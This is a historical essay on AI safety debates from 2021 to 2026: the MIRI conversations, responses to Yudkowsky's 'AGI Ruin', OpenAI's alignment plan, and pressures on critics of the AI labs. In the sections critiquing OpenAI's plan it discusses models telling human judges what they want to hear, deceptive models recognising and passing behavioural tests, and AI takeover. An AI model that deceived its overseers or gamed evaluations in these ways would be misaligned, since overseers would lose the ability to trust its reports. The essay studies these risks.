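At the end of the series, Ngo estimated that the debate had moved him "about 15%" of the way toward Yudkowsky's position. Most of the shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be for people to coordinate. Less came from his theory of intelligence, which Ngo found fairly plausible but too weak to support Yudkowsky's conclusions. This is a little surprising, since Yudkowsky had insisted the problem was mainly technical. Ngo thought further debate would probably run into the same underlying disagreements, and suggested that people try to reason from Yudkowsky's perspective and find new arguments for his view.

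Yudkowsky conceded some smaller points. He said he had been surprised that systems with such simple designs could learn general skills. He thought this made it more plausible that AI would spend a while at an interesting level below superintelligence, though he wasn't sure that would help. He also thought the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein was a little wider than he had believed, because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating the world's best. But when Ngo asked whether Christiano's arguments had changed his view of the progress to expect before takeoff, Yudkowsky couldn't remember being moved by them at all and credited AlphaZero and the success of deep learning instead.

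In March 2022 several participants answered readers' questions in a closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Christiano said he had joined because he thought Yudkowsky was overselling his way of reasoning about the future, and Christiano remained somewhat skeptical of it. Shah still thought his own model fitted reality better than Yudkowsky's. Soares complained that hardly anyone hopeful about AGI described a single good outcome in full detail, which would show whether its parts were consistent. He urged Shah to do so the next time Shah talked to Yudkowsky.

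None of the participants reported that a lab had changed its plans. Ngo at OpenAI and Shah at DeepMind had heard the argument, but they were researchers and did not run either company. Yudkowsky said he did not know whether Hassabis understood the danger, and assumed he did only for the sake of discussion.

There is no public record of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic setting up the closed groups Yudkowsky described. The lack of a record is weaker evidence here than for most proposals, because a lab that set up such a group properly would not announce it. DeepMind did delay its paper on Gopher, but that was a large company project. Yudkowsky wanted small groups that might never publish their discoveries, and whose members' careers would not suffer for it.

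OpenAI's handling of its Olympiad model in 2025 is closer to one part of what he asked for. The company announced the result but did not plan to release a model of that ability for many months. That put it on the second step of his scale, though he would have wanted it on the first. Within days of the contest, everyone in the field knew from the company that a general language model could achieve this result.

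## Demands that labs publish their alignment plans, 2022

In the 2021 conversations, Eliezer Yudkowsky told a few lab researchers why he expected their employers to fail. In June 2022 he made the case to a general audience in "AGI Ruin", a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. By the end of that year, members of DeepMind's alignment team had answered the list point by point, OpenAI had published an alignment plan, and MIRI was publicly asking Anthropic and DeepMind for theirs.

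### The charge that nobody had a plan

Most of the list is about why alignment is difficult, and much of it repeats what Yudkowsky had argued the year before. Near the end he turned to the people building AI. He wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written plan decades earlier and would not keep it secret. He said he could immediately find a gaping hole in every plan he knew of. He thought most organizations had no plan, and that few of them even realized they ought to write a fake one for appearances.

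Yudkowsky also disliked that researchers would propose a way to align AI and leave somebody else, usually him, to prove that it would fail. He wanted the people in charge to look for the flaws in their own plans.

Yudkowsky asked how a lab could use any given proposal to align a system capable of a pivotal act, such as his old example of shutting down every GPU in the world. He expected proposals to fail because the system would be too weak for the job, or so powerful that the proposal no longer explained why it was safe. He said he would accept a powerful AGI that did the job with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people.

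Writing an alignment plan was much easier for a lab than persuading Yudkowsky to accept one he had rejected, because his test assumed that a pivotal act was necessary, and many people at the labs did not believe that.

### DeepMind's alignment team answers the list

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team, speaking for themselves and not for the company, rated the arguments. Their colleague Victoria Krakovna published the results on August 12, 2022, as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The summary listed nine arguments with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team.

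| Subject of the arguments | Total | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most divided | Not picked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Technical difficulties | 27 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| The state of the field | 7 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 43 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 14 |

The team largely conceded that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training a system on a goal doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it, and that accepting correction tends to conflict with goal-directed planning.

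"There's no plan" was among the four arguments the team rejected most. Team members thought a world could survive without the kind of plan they imagined Yudkowsky wanted. One respondent wrote that, depending on what counts as a plan, either a plan already existed or many surviving worlds don't have one.

Another of the four was the claim that somebody must perform a pivotal act. The team agreed that the period of acute danger had to end, but not that a few people had to end it with a single action. Some respondents thought people could end it by cooperating, perhaps with help from fairly narrow AI. One expected most of the world to support not building an extremely ambitious AGI, so everyone else would have to restrain only the small minority who wanted to build it.

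The counts overstate how far the team agreed with Yudkowsky, because respondents often accepted an argument as stated but thought it mattered less for the overall risk. For example, they mostly agreed that some problems would first appear in dangerous systems, but added that researchers could create harmless examples earlier. Krakovna acknowledged in her write-up that collecting two separate ratings would have been better.

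The survey also produced a list of questions behind the disagreements. One was whether AI would become useful for alignment before or after it became capable of advanced deception, a question Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo had been unable to settle in 2021. Looking back about a year later, Krakovna thought deception had so far lagged a bit behind usefulness, though this could change.

Krakovna also reported that the team was by then working on nearly everything it had listed as an implication of the survey, including better ways to monitor what models can do. That is weak evidence of Yudkowsky's influence, since the team had described some of this as work to "continue and expand". The team's opinions were also not a plan for DeepMind, since it could make recommendations about the company's projects but could not stop them.

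### OpenAI's plan in three steps

On August 24, 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became. They wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research better than people and have it search for such a solution, rather than find one themselves.

The first step was to train models on people's ratings of their answers, the method that Shah and Yudkowsky had debated in 2021. OpenAI had used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. This training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power spent on GPT-3's original training, yet people preferred InstructGPT to an ordinary model 100 times its size. InstructGPT still gave false answers and did not reliably refuse harmful requests.

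Leike, Schulman and Wu did not expect human feedback to be enough to align AGI, because it works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. A model more capable than its judges might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

The second step was therefore to train AI to help the judges. Someone who hasn't read a book can't easily rate a summary of it, so OpenAI trained a model to summarize the chapters for the person doing the rating. Another model wrote criticisms of its own answers, and people who had these criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that OpenAI had asked other people to make plausible but wrong. OpenAI hoped to repeat the process, with each AI helping people to supervise a more capable one.

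In the third step, AI would take over the alignment research itself, and human researchers would spend more and more time reviewing it. This relies on the claim that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it. The three researchers thought the AI could be fairly narrow, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields. They considered language models a good starting point because they are trained on a great deal of text about human values and don't pursue goals of their own "out of the box".

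OpenAI acknowledged several limitations of its plan. It said it was underinvesting in robustness and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also warned that AI assistants might amplify small errors, and that the lessons of InstructGPT might be useless if progress came in jumps. The hardest part of alignment, it added, might not be about feedback. OpenAI also cautioned that the weakest models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case it would get little help from its own systems.

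### Hilton's corrections

Around the same time, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton (2022) tried to correct the safety community's beliefs about the company in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He began by confirming some unflattering impressions, including that about 100 researchers worked on capabilities compared with 30 on alignment, and that most employees had not joined mainly to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

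Hilton then disputed the misconception that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team when Anthropic's founders left, four were still at OpenAI and none had gone to Anthropic, though this did not count the interpretability researchers. Hilton also wrote that OpenAI was not purely a for-profit company and that it was aware of the danger of a race, since its Charter contained the promise to stop and assist. Hilton added that its leaders did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe, and that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun spending half his time on safety.

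Hilton disclosed that Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had reviewed a draft. The corrections may still be right, and a company trying to flatter itself would be unlikely to have volunteered the ratio of 100 to 30. But the corrections are mostly about what OpenAI's leaders knew and cared about, while the critics were more worried about what the company would do when safety conflicted with staying ahead.

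### MIRI's challenge

In early December 2022, Bensinger published *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* on behalf of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at MIRI. The two expressed "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish a plan, although they disagreed with the plan itself, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. The labs could leave out sensitive details, and their plans could branch where the right course depended on something they did not yet know.

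The critics argued that a plan was useful because it forces a lab to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and notice when new evidence undermines an assumption. They thought so even though they did not expect events to follow anybody's plan. They also hoped the labs would start competing to have the sanest plan.

Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no secret plan, good or bad. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans, or pieces of plans, but that neither organization had agreed on one. Bensinger admitted that MIRI had not shown the labs a draft, and hoped the impression was completely wrong.

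Soares's guess was more accurate for DeepMind. On November 25, about a week before the challenge, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2022), had collected the team's posts on the subject in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*. The team had been publishing these posts since the spring, but individual researchers wrote them, and they did not commit the company to anything.

One reader asked what MIRI's own plan was. Bensinger answered that it had no organizational plan for solving alignment. It had committed fully to a research program in 2017, but concluded in late 2020 that the program was progressing too slowly. Since then it had been making sure that any idea with "even a tiny scrap of hope" got funding. MIRI could fairly reply that it didn't owe anyone a plan for controlling AGI, because it wasn't building it.

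Bensinger recommended that labs find the pivotal act that would be easiest to align an AI to perform. DeepMind's team had just rejected the need for such an act. Another reader objected to giving this advice to people at the frontier of capabilities, arguing that a pivotal act would require excellent judgment and that these people had shown poor judgment by working on capabilities at all.

Leike thanked the commenters and said he would be excited to see more critiques. On December 5 he published a longer defense, whose opening is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He gave five reasons for optimism:

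1. AI had developed in a favorable direction. A few years earlier, the likely path to AGI had been to train agents to win games, and these would have known little about human values.
2. OpenAI had a modest goal. It only had to align a system that could make more progress on alignment than people could.
3. Evaluating work is generally easier than producing it.
4. OpenAI could improve its methods in steps and measure the results.
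5. Language models would be smart enough to do useful alignment research.

Leike also accepted that the burden of proof is always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned. Under this rule, a lab can't argue that the last system was fine and ask its critics to show what has changed.

### The helper would speed up capabilities too

One person who took up MIRI's challenge argued that OpenAI needed at least one of three things to be true: its AI assistants would be useful only for alignment, they would be useful for everything but OpenAI would keep them away from capabilities researchers, or everyone would use them and there would somehow still be enough time to solve alignment. The critic believed none of these. When another reader pointed out that the first condition was too strict, the critic agreed to ask instead how much the assistants would speed up each kind of research and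 who would get to use them.

Suppose, using invented totals, that solving alignment takes 300 researcher-years and building a dangerous AGI takes 500. With OpenAI's 30 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, alignment would take ten years and the AGI five. An assistant that triples everyone's output cuts these times to 3.3 and 1.7 years. The AGI still comes first, and everyone else has less time to react. Alignment comes first only if the assistant speeds it up more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities.

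Leike had already acknowledged the danger in a March 2022 post, quoted in *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, where he wrote that machine learning research might already be getting automated by the time OpenAI's system made significant contributions to alignment. But he thought that progress in machine learning depended mostly on computing power, so tripling the researchers' output would not triple its speed. He argued that alignment still had to sort out its basic concepts, so it might gain more from a clever assistant. Once AI was doing the research, a lab could also speed up alignment by giving alignment work more GPUs, which he thought would be easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about.

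*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan*, a long critique from December 30, tentatively took the opposite view, that capabilities research should be easier to automate because it has clearer benchmarks, its results are easier to check, and it makes money. The critique also warned that a well-meaning researcher might justify building a slightly larger assistant because the current one doubles the speed of alignment research, the larger one might multiply it by ten, and every model so far has been safe. Repeating this reasoning would eventually prove fatal, it argued, but a lab that stopped might lose to a competitor that continued.

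This is the most convincing objection because it holds even if nobody involved is stupid or reckless. Leike also argued that somebody would automate machine learning research regardless of what OpenAI's safety team did. Another commenter asked why, in that case, the team shouldn't leave that work to others and spend its time on interpretability.

### How would anyone know the plan was failing?

The critic who had listed the three possibilities found that OpenAI's plan made many assumptions but included no way to notice if one was false. OpenAI meant to learn by trial and error, which works if the early errors are visible and small. The critic wanted OpenAI to state its assumptions, make predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure that would force it to change course. Without these steps, OpenAI could keep building more capable models, hoping each time that the new one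 would be good enough to help.

The December 30 critique broke the plan into six steps and checked which ones OpenAI had covered:

| What has to happen | How well OpenAI had covered it |
|---|---|
| Build an AI assistant | Adequately |
| Use it mainly for alignment, and slow capabilities if necessary | Inadequately |
| Evaluate the ideas it proposes | Unclear |
| Decide when a more powerful assistant is safe to build | Not at all |
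| Use AI to end the danger from everyone else's AI | Not at all |
| Work out what future people want | Not at all |

The last two are a lot to expect from a document about alignment research, and OpenAI had said it was leaving out questions such as whose values an AI should follow. The fourth is a more serious omission, because a lab has to make that decision every time it trains a larger model.

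Leike acknowledged that alignment researchers disagreed about whether his measurements pointed in the right direction, but thought they could at least verify progress toward short-term goals. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* replied that people's ratings of InstructGPT are almost no evidence of whether a much more capable model would deceive them.

Another commenter on MIRI's challenge used probability to explain why. In an example with invented numbers, half of all candidate models are deceptive, and honest models pass a certain test 99% of the time while deceptive ones pass 50% of the time. If a model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls from 50% to about 34%. But if deceptive models are intelligent enough to recognize the test, they will pass it as often as honest ones, and the chance stays at 50% no matter how many such tests a model passes. The commenter concluded that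 above a certain level of intelligence, developers can't select for good values by looking at behavior.

This is a good argument against relying on behavior alone. Developers might still learn something by looking inside the model, which makes OpenAI's admission that it was underinvesting in interpretability more worrying. Leike placed some hope in the reward model, the part of the training system that predicts what people will approve of. Developers could test it extensively, including with examples designed to cause errors, and perhaps partly understand how it worked.

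### A helper that is already dangerous

OpenAI had conceded that a useful assistant might be too dangerous to use, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that doing science requires the kind of planning that makes AI dangerous. In a forum discussion of Leike's reply, *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach*, an alignment researcher suggested separating assisting research from doing it. Google Docs assists alignment research and does no planning. An AI that makes researchers 20% more productive might be just as harmless, but it wouldn't count as a plan for solving alignment. An AI that did the research by itself would count, but it probably couldn't do the research without planning.

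The researcher also worried about OpenAI's incentives. An assistant that started to plan would probably get better at its job, so its developers might encourage the planning while noticing only that the assistant was improving.

In his answer, Leike asked how much planning an AI would need in order to do 95% or 99% of the work. He gave the example of a program trained to prove theorems, which plans its proofs but has no goals for anything that happens after the current theorem. The December 30 critique agreed that a theorem prover would be safe and useful, but said people would still have to find a promising idea, develop it, and turn it into a precise mathematical statement, so a lab might need a less obviously safe AI for those earlier stages.

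Leike conceded more when someone asked about philosophy. He said evaluation is often much harder in that field, and he wasn't sure it was always easier than generation. He could imagine a "highly charismatic AI-written manifesto" that was persuasive and very difficult to refute. He thought preventing the most serious risks would require solving only a few new philosophical problems. The questioner replied that even a few could be a big problem.

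The concession matters because Leike described alignment as a field without settled foundations. People in such a field spend much of their time arguing about which concepts to use, and those arguments are hard to check. The lack of foundations was his reason for thinking that AI could help alignment research more than capabilities research, but it was also a reason to doubt that people could evaluate the help.

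Even so, OpenAI's critics had no better plan that a lab was likely to adopt. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, though pessimistic about the whole field, described this general approach as probably the closest thing to "an actual, plausible plan".

### What the labs published next

A commenter on MIRI's challenge later listed the labs' statements with their dates, as if DeepMind and Anthropic had replied to it. Their statements came about three months after the challenge, but the timing does not show why they made them.

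| Date | Event | Known connection with outside critics |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Altman publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Soares had commented on a draft |
| March 7, 2023 | DeepMind's alignment team describes its strategy | The team listed which of Yudkowsky's arguments it accepted and which it rejected |
| March 8, 2023 | Anthropic publishes its views on AI safety | None beyond the timing |
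| July 2023 | OpenAI creates its Superalignment team | None; it expands the 2022 plan |
| April 2025 | DeepMind publishes a long paper on AGI safety | None |

In March, DeepMind's team was plainly responding to Yudkowsky's arguments, but it had already responded to them the previous August, before MIRI challenged anyone to publish a plan.

Anthropic's statement is roughly the branching plan MIRI had asked for. It considered what the company would do if alignment turned out to be easy, difficult or close to impossible. In the last case, Anthropic intended to collect evidence and sound the alarm. But the company would have had good reason to explain itself in March 2023 even if MIRI had never asked. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, in the same week as MIRI's challenge, and suddenly far more people wanted to know what AI companies thought about safety. Anthropic was also about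 to release Claude.

Altman's post is the only one of these statements that an outside critic is known to have seen before publication. In *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Soares reported that Altman had shared a draft with him, and published his own comments on it. Soares thought the final version cut or reworded some sentences to allow for a wider range of views, sometimes including MIRI's, but did not really engage with the arguments. His comments probably changed some of the wording, but there is no sign that they changed what OpenAI did.

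The published post touched on the objection about missing signals. Altman wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models could shift, "in which case we would significantly change our plans". He did not specify what would count as a shift or who would decide.

In July 2023 Leike said on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP that OpenAI wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027 and was committing 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. He and Sutskever would lead the new team. Leike told 80,000 Hours he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

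One outside critic, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the announcement as a "real and meaningful commitment" but remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, which did not seem to make the hard parts of the problem easier. OpenAI had promised much more money and computing power for the approach that MIRI had rejected. Any influence MIRI had on this commitment came from making alignment seem urgent.

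OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when its two leaders left. According to a copy of his website on Longterm Wiki, Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic. He was the main author of the plan that MIRI had praised but rejected, and Anthropic was one of the two labs MIRI had asked for a plan.

DeepMind's paper came 28 months after the challenge, much too late to be called a reply, but it contained some of the open competition between plans that MIRI had hoped for. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper criticized Anthropic for putting less emphasis on rigorous training, oversight and security, and OpenAI for focusing too much on alignment research. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the paper an "admirable effort" but told Fortune that "much more is needed".

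DeepMind's researchers did not share MIRI's view of the problem either. Rohin Shah, who now leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment, told Wiblin that there is no particularly compelling argument that AI will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he considers that outcome plausible enough to justify a lot of work.

MIRI remained dissatisfied after OpenAI published another account of its thinking. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI objected that OpenAI was using scientific uncertainty as an excuse to keep racing. It also pointed out that one of OpenAI's examples of a scalable safety method was still the June 2022 experiment with AI-written criticisms.

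### Automated alignment research in 2026

In 2022 the third step of OpenAI's plan was only a forecast. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an assessment of Yudkowsky's list, reports that by April 2026 developers were already using AI very heavily in AI research and had not yet seen the sharp jump in capabilities that he expected. This favors Leike, whose plan needed AI to become useful before it became dangerous.

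A commenter on the assessment disagreed about how much AI was contributing. The commenter wrote that AI was only starting to be able to try out ideas on its own without going in circles, and that it still depended on people, partly because it could not evaluate itself for long periods. The commenter was therefore not surprised that no sharp jump had come.

If the commenter is right about evaluation, the critics' case is stronger. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* had predicted in 2022 that AI would help most with concrete problems where progress is easy to verify and there are clear metrics to aim for.

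Weak evaluation becomes more of a problem as AI produces more research. Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike* summarizes a later post in which Leike argued that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. He suggested that a lab could have an AI somewhat short of superintelligence do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. By one estimate, only about 300 people worked on alignment full-time in 2022. A field that size would take ten years to produce three thousand researcher-years of work, and somebody would have to decide within months which parts of it to trust.

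Leike thinks the hardest test is still to come. He said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

People also still disagree about how well anyone would notice that the plan was failing. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* argued that developers only have to get safely from each model to the next, and don't need a method that works on GPT-3 to keep working on GPT-5.4. Another commenter answered that Anthropic's plan seemed to be to use every method it had on its models and hope that this would be enough once they could automate AI research. The commenter read Anthropic's own reports as showing that it was becoming less sure of its models' alignment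 as they became more capable. If that reading is right, outsiders now have something like the warning signal that critics asked for in 2022, but they still don't know how bad the signal would have to get before a lab stopped.

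## How free outside researchers were to criticize labs

When OpenAI launched on December 11, 2015, Nate Soares ran MIRI and did not work for OpenAI, and nothing obvious stopped him from writing what he thought of it. MIRI published his warm welcome that day. In it, he mentioned his talks with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, reported their "keen interest" in making sure that AI had a positive impact, and said he looked forward to collaborating with them.

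In his November 2021 correction, Soares crossed out the sentence about his hopes for alignment research, leaving it legible, and explained that he had written it "only from the optimism" and left out his pessimism. He may have remembered being a little more pessimistic than he was, since in the six years between the post and the correction OpenAI had built GPT-3 and lost several of its best-known safety researchers. But the correction made him look less candid, and people rarely correct old posts for that purpose, which is some reason to believe him.

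He did not explain why he had left the pessimism out, but the post suggests some ordinary reasons. He hoped to work with OpenAI's founders, and predicting at the outset that they would do harm might have made them unwilling to meet again. MIRI was also running its winter fundraiser, which the post advertised, and Peter Thiel had given money to both MIRI and OpenAI.

### The 2021 argument over speaking in public

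A month before Soares's correction, readers of LessWrong argued about whether to discuss OpenAI's harmful effects in public. One user had reposted Eliezer Yudkowsky's Twitter attack on OpenAI's launch and asked, among other things, whether debating it was a good idea. Another asked why anyone should be more hesitant to discuss OpenAI than Microsoft or the European Union. The only reason anyone offered was a higher chance of insulting "individual people who matter".

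Lincoln Quirk favored keeping discussion of OpenAI off public forums. He thought a debate would have no effect on OpenAI but could start a culture war. A longer reply in the same thread gave more reasons to avoid public criticism, and its writer preferred one-on-one meetings. According to the reply, people on a forum didn't know OpenAI's plans or incentives, so their proposals would probably be useless to it. Many OpenAI employees had come out of the same community, would find it painful to see friends apparently plotting against them, and might cut off contact. Managers had dealt with plenty of bad publicity by then and could tell staff to ignore critics who didn't understand the company. Employees with doubts might quit, leaving behind colleagues who were less willing to listen. The writer also thought that hearing a bad argument makes it easier to dismiss a better one that resembles it.

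Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization that MIRI supported in its early days, had once thought much the same. She said she had acted as if a "benevolent conspiracy" had worked out which conversations would help and which would do harm. By 2021 she believed less in any such group. She also thought people needed to reason in public forums, because no working private forum kept a record and reached across organizations as a LessWrong thread does. She agreed that a culture war would be harmful, but her remedy was to try unusually hard to argue fairly.

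An OpenAI employee of more than five years wrote that the answer they agreed with most was Salamon's. The subject had made them "deeply uncomfortable and anxious" countless times, and newer colleagues were suffering too, but they still wanted people to discuss it openly. They were less keen on debating what technology executives thought of each other. This was one person who chose to comment on a site they evidently liked, so the comment is weak evidence of how most of OpenAI's staff felt. It does count against the prediction that open criticism would simply drive staff away.

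Quirk also overlooked the people reading the debate when claiming it would have no effect. One participant pointed out that many of them cared about alignment and might change how they dealt with OpenAI. They could turn down its jobs or stop recommending them, even if OpenAI didn't change its views.

In a similar argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter sensibly proposed that people put more work than usual into comments that might give offence. The commenter reasoned that an offhand insult and a careful criticism may do equal damage to relations with a lab, but the careful criticism is much more likely to do some good. Nick Bostrom's paper on openness easily meets this standard, but Yudkowsky's tweet does not, because readers had to guess what exactly OpenAI was still doing wrong.

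### Shared funders and friends

The field was small enough that a critic's funder, reviewers and target might all know one another. When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, four technical advisers helped judge MIRI's papers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. At least three of them worked at OpenAI at some point, and Olah and Amodei later left it for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's yearly budget. Its reservations included MIRI's undiplomatic manner, which it thought might do more damage in future.

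The smaller grant had much more to do with the quality of MIRI's research than with its blunt talk. Open Philanthropy compared the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. But anyone at MIRI who read the assessment also learned that blunt talk could count against the next grant.

Funders also had ties to the labs. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; the foundation had disclosed their engagement in 2017. In a comment about selling or donating equity, preserved in *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that the equity carried important voting rights, so giving it all up could affect how the company was governed. He added that even without the equity he "could still not claim impartiality" because of his marriage. This was awkward for any group that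 wanted Open Philanthropy's money and had harsh criticism of Anthropic.

Oliver Habryka, whose organization runs LessWrong, later claimed that Open Philanthropy used to be extremely sensitive about criticism of the labs. In his view, it relaxed about OpenAI after the fight over Altman's dismissal, when it had no goodwill left there to protect. He thought criticizing Anthropic was still "slightly risky" for a grantee, especially one who said outright that the company was harmful and should stop. Habryka warned that he was partly speculating, and he was not a neutral source, since he believed his own organization could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Another commenter, who disagreed with him on many points, said that people around the foundation had a strong habit of checking with others before saying or doing anything.

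Habryka said that the Alignment Research Center and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 for a similar reason.

Friendships also discouraged criticism, and grantmakers could not change that. In an earlier LessWrong discussion about OpenAI's effect on the risk from AI, a former MIRI employee wrote that it is very easy to publish the names of three OpenAI researchers who are making the world safer, but very hard to publish the names of three who are making it more dangerous. Publishing the second list would hurt the critic socially and could put the people on it in physical danger. The commenter added that the people who knew most about OpenAI were also the closest to it, and so were probably the most careful about what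 they said.

### Hopes of cooperation and of jobs

Critics who expected one of these labs to build AGI had another reason to be polite, because the lab's leaders would then make the most important decisions. Scott Alexander, posting as Scott Siskind, imagined OpenAI's top executives meeting to decide whether to assign 10% or 20% of their copies of GPT-6 to alignment work. He thought their choice might depend on whether they associated alignment with people they admired in Silicon Valley or with a political faction they despised. Alexander had himself published one of the sharpest early attacks on OpenAI, so his argument is best read as being about how to criticize a lab rather than as a reason to keep quiet.

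*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) argued that critics criticized OpenAI too often because its products and public statements gave them so much material, and that other companies would learn from this to be less forthright. GPT-2 is a fair example, since OpenAI could have avoided the mockery by keeping its worries private.

An OpenAI employee made a related complaint after Jacob Hilton posted corrections about the company and a reader replied with a similar post about a different company. The employee called such rhetoric an excellent way to discourage OpenAI's staff from ever engaging with the alignment community. When someone objected, the employee apologized in case this had sounded like a threat and said they had no intention of withdrawing. The worry about discouraging staff was reasonable, but it can justify withholding almost any criticism, since a critic can always hope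 for a better hearing later.

Soares handled the problem better in 2023 than he had in 2015. His published comments on Altman's draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond* included several positive ones, largely because he wanted to encourage whoever had written the more reasonable paragraphs. He also stated his disagreements bluntly. He did not expect Altman to agree at once, but he thought their views were more likely to converge if Altman understood his claims and felt free to push back. MIRI was blunter still in its later response to OpenAI's account of its safety thinking, writing that OpenAI often made decisions that would be "dangerously misguided" by the company's own earlier standards.

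It is harder to say how many people kept quiet because they wanted a job, since they had an obvious reason not to admit it. The former MIRI employee who wrote about naming researchers also advised people who took safety seriously to consider working at OpenAI, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours listed the company's vacancies. A student who hoped for one of these jobs had an obvious reason not to attack the company in public.

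By 2024 some people wanted to end this arrangement. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* asked 80,000 Hours and similar groups to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs, and its author thought there was a weaker case for dropping Anthropic's too. The author chose not to show the post to the organizations concerned, having found private discussion of such things "more paralyzing than helpful". MIRI had taken a similar view of its 2022 challenge to the labs, explaining that if critics have to check with an organization first, some will be too intimidated to email it and will never publish their criticism. MIRI assumed it would gladly show such posts to a lab that asked.

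### What outsiders could not find out

Outsiders learned very little from the departures from OpenAI around the end of 2020, which should have been valuable evidence about the company. Alexander wrote that most of its top alignment researchers had left "for poorly-understood reasons". On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone suggested that before proposing any action against OpenAI, people should ask those researchers whether they had lost confidence in it. The person who had started the discussion searched for about an hour, found public contact details for only five former employees, and wrote to all of them, including an anonymous form for anyone who preferred it. Geoffrey Irving, who had already told the forum that people like himself felt constrained, thought it unlikely that any other departed safety researcher would make a statement for the time being.

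One objection to the critics in the LessWrong debate was that they didn't understand OpenAI. This was often true, but most of the people who could have corrected them had worked at the company, and some had signed agreements that made it costly to speak.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

The best-known dispute of this period about an insider's freedom to criticize took place at Google, DeepMind's parent company, where Timnit Gebru helped lead a team studying AI ethics. She belonged to a different community from MIRI's and worried more about present harms than about AGI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text and can mislead people who mistake fluent writing for understanding.

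Google told Timnit Gebru to withdraw the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru replied with conditions and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In early December 2020, Google said it was accepting her resignation immediately, citing an email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Google had received the paper for review a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored too much relevant research. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized for the distrust the episode had caused and promised a review.

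Dean's complaints about the paper may have had some merit, but peer reviewers ordinarily deal with complaints of that kind. One of Gebru's co-authors, the linguist Emily Bender, worked at the University of Washington, so Google could not make her withdraw anything. The paper came out in March 2021. Bender and Gebru had made the same criticisms in it, but only Gebru, who worked for Google, lost her job.

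### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which might be worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned that April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to build AGI responsibly, understood that he had 60 days to sign. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, fired from OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave up close to $1 million for the same reason. Aschenbrenner said that the company had reprimanded him for giving the board a memo about weak security, and later told him that it was firing him rather than just warning him because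 of the memo. OpenAI officially said that it fired him for leaking information, and it told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised had not led to his departure.

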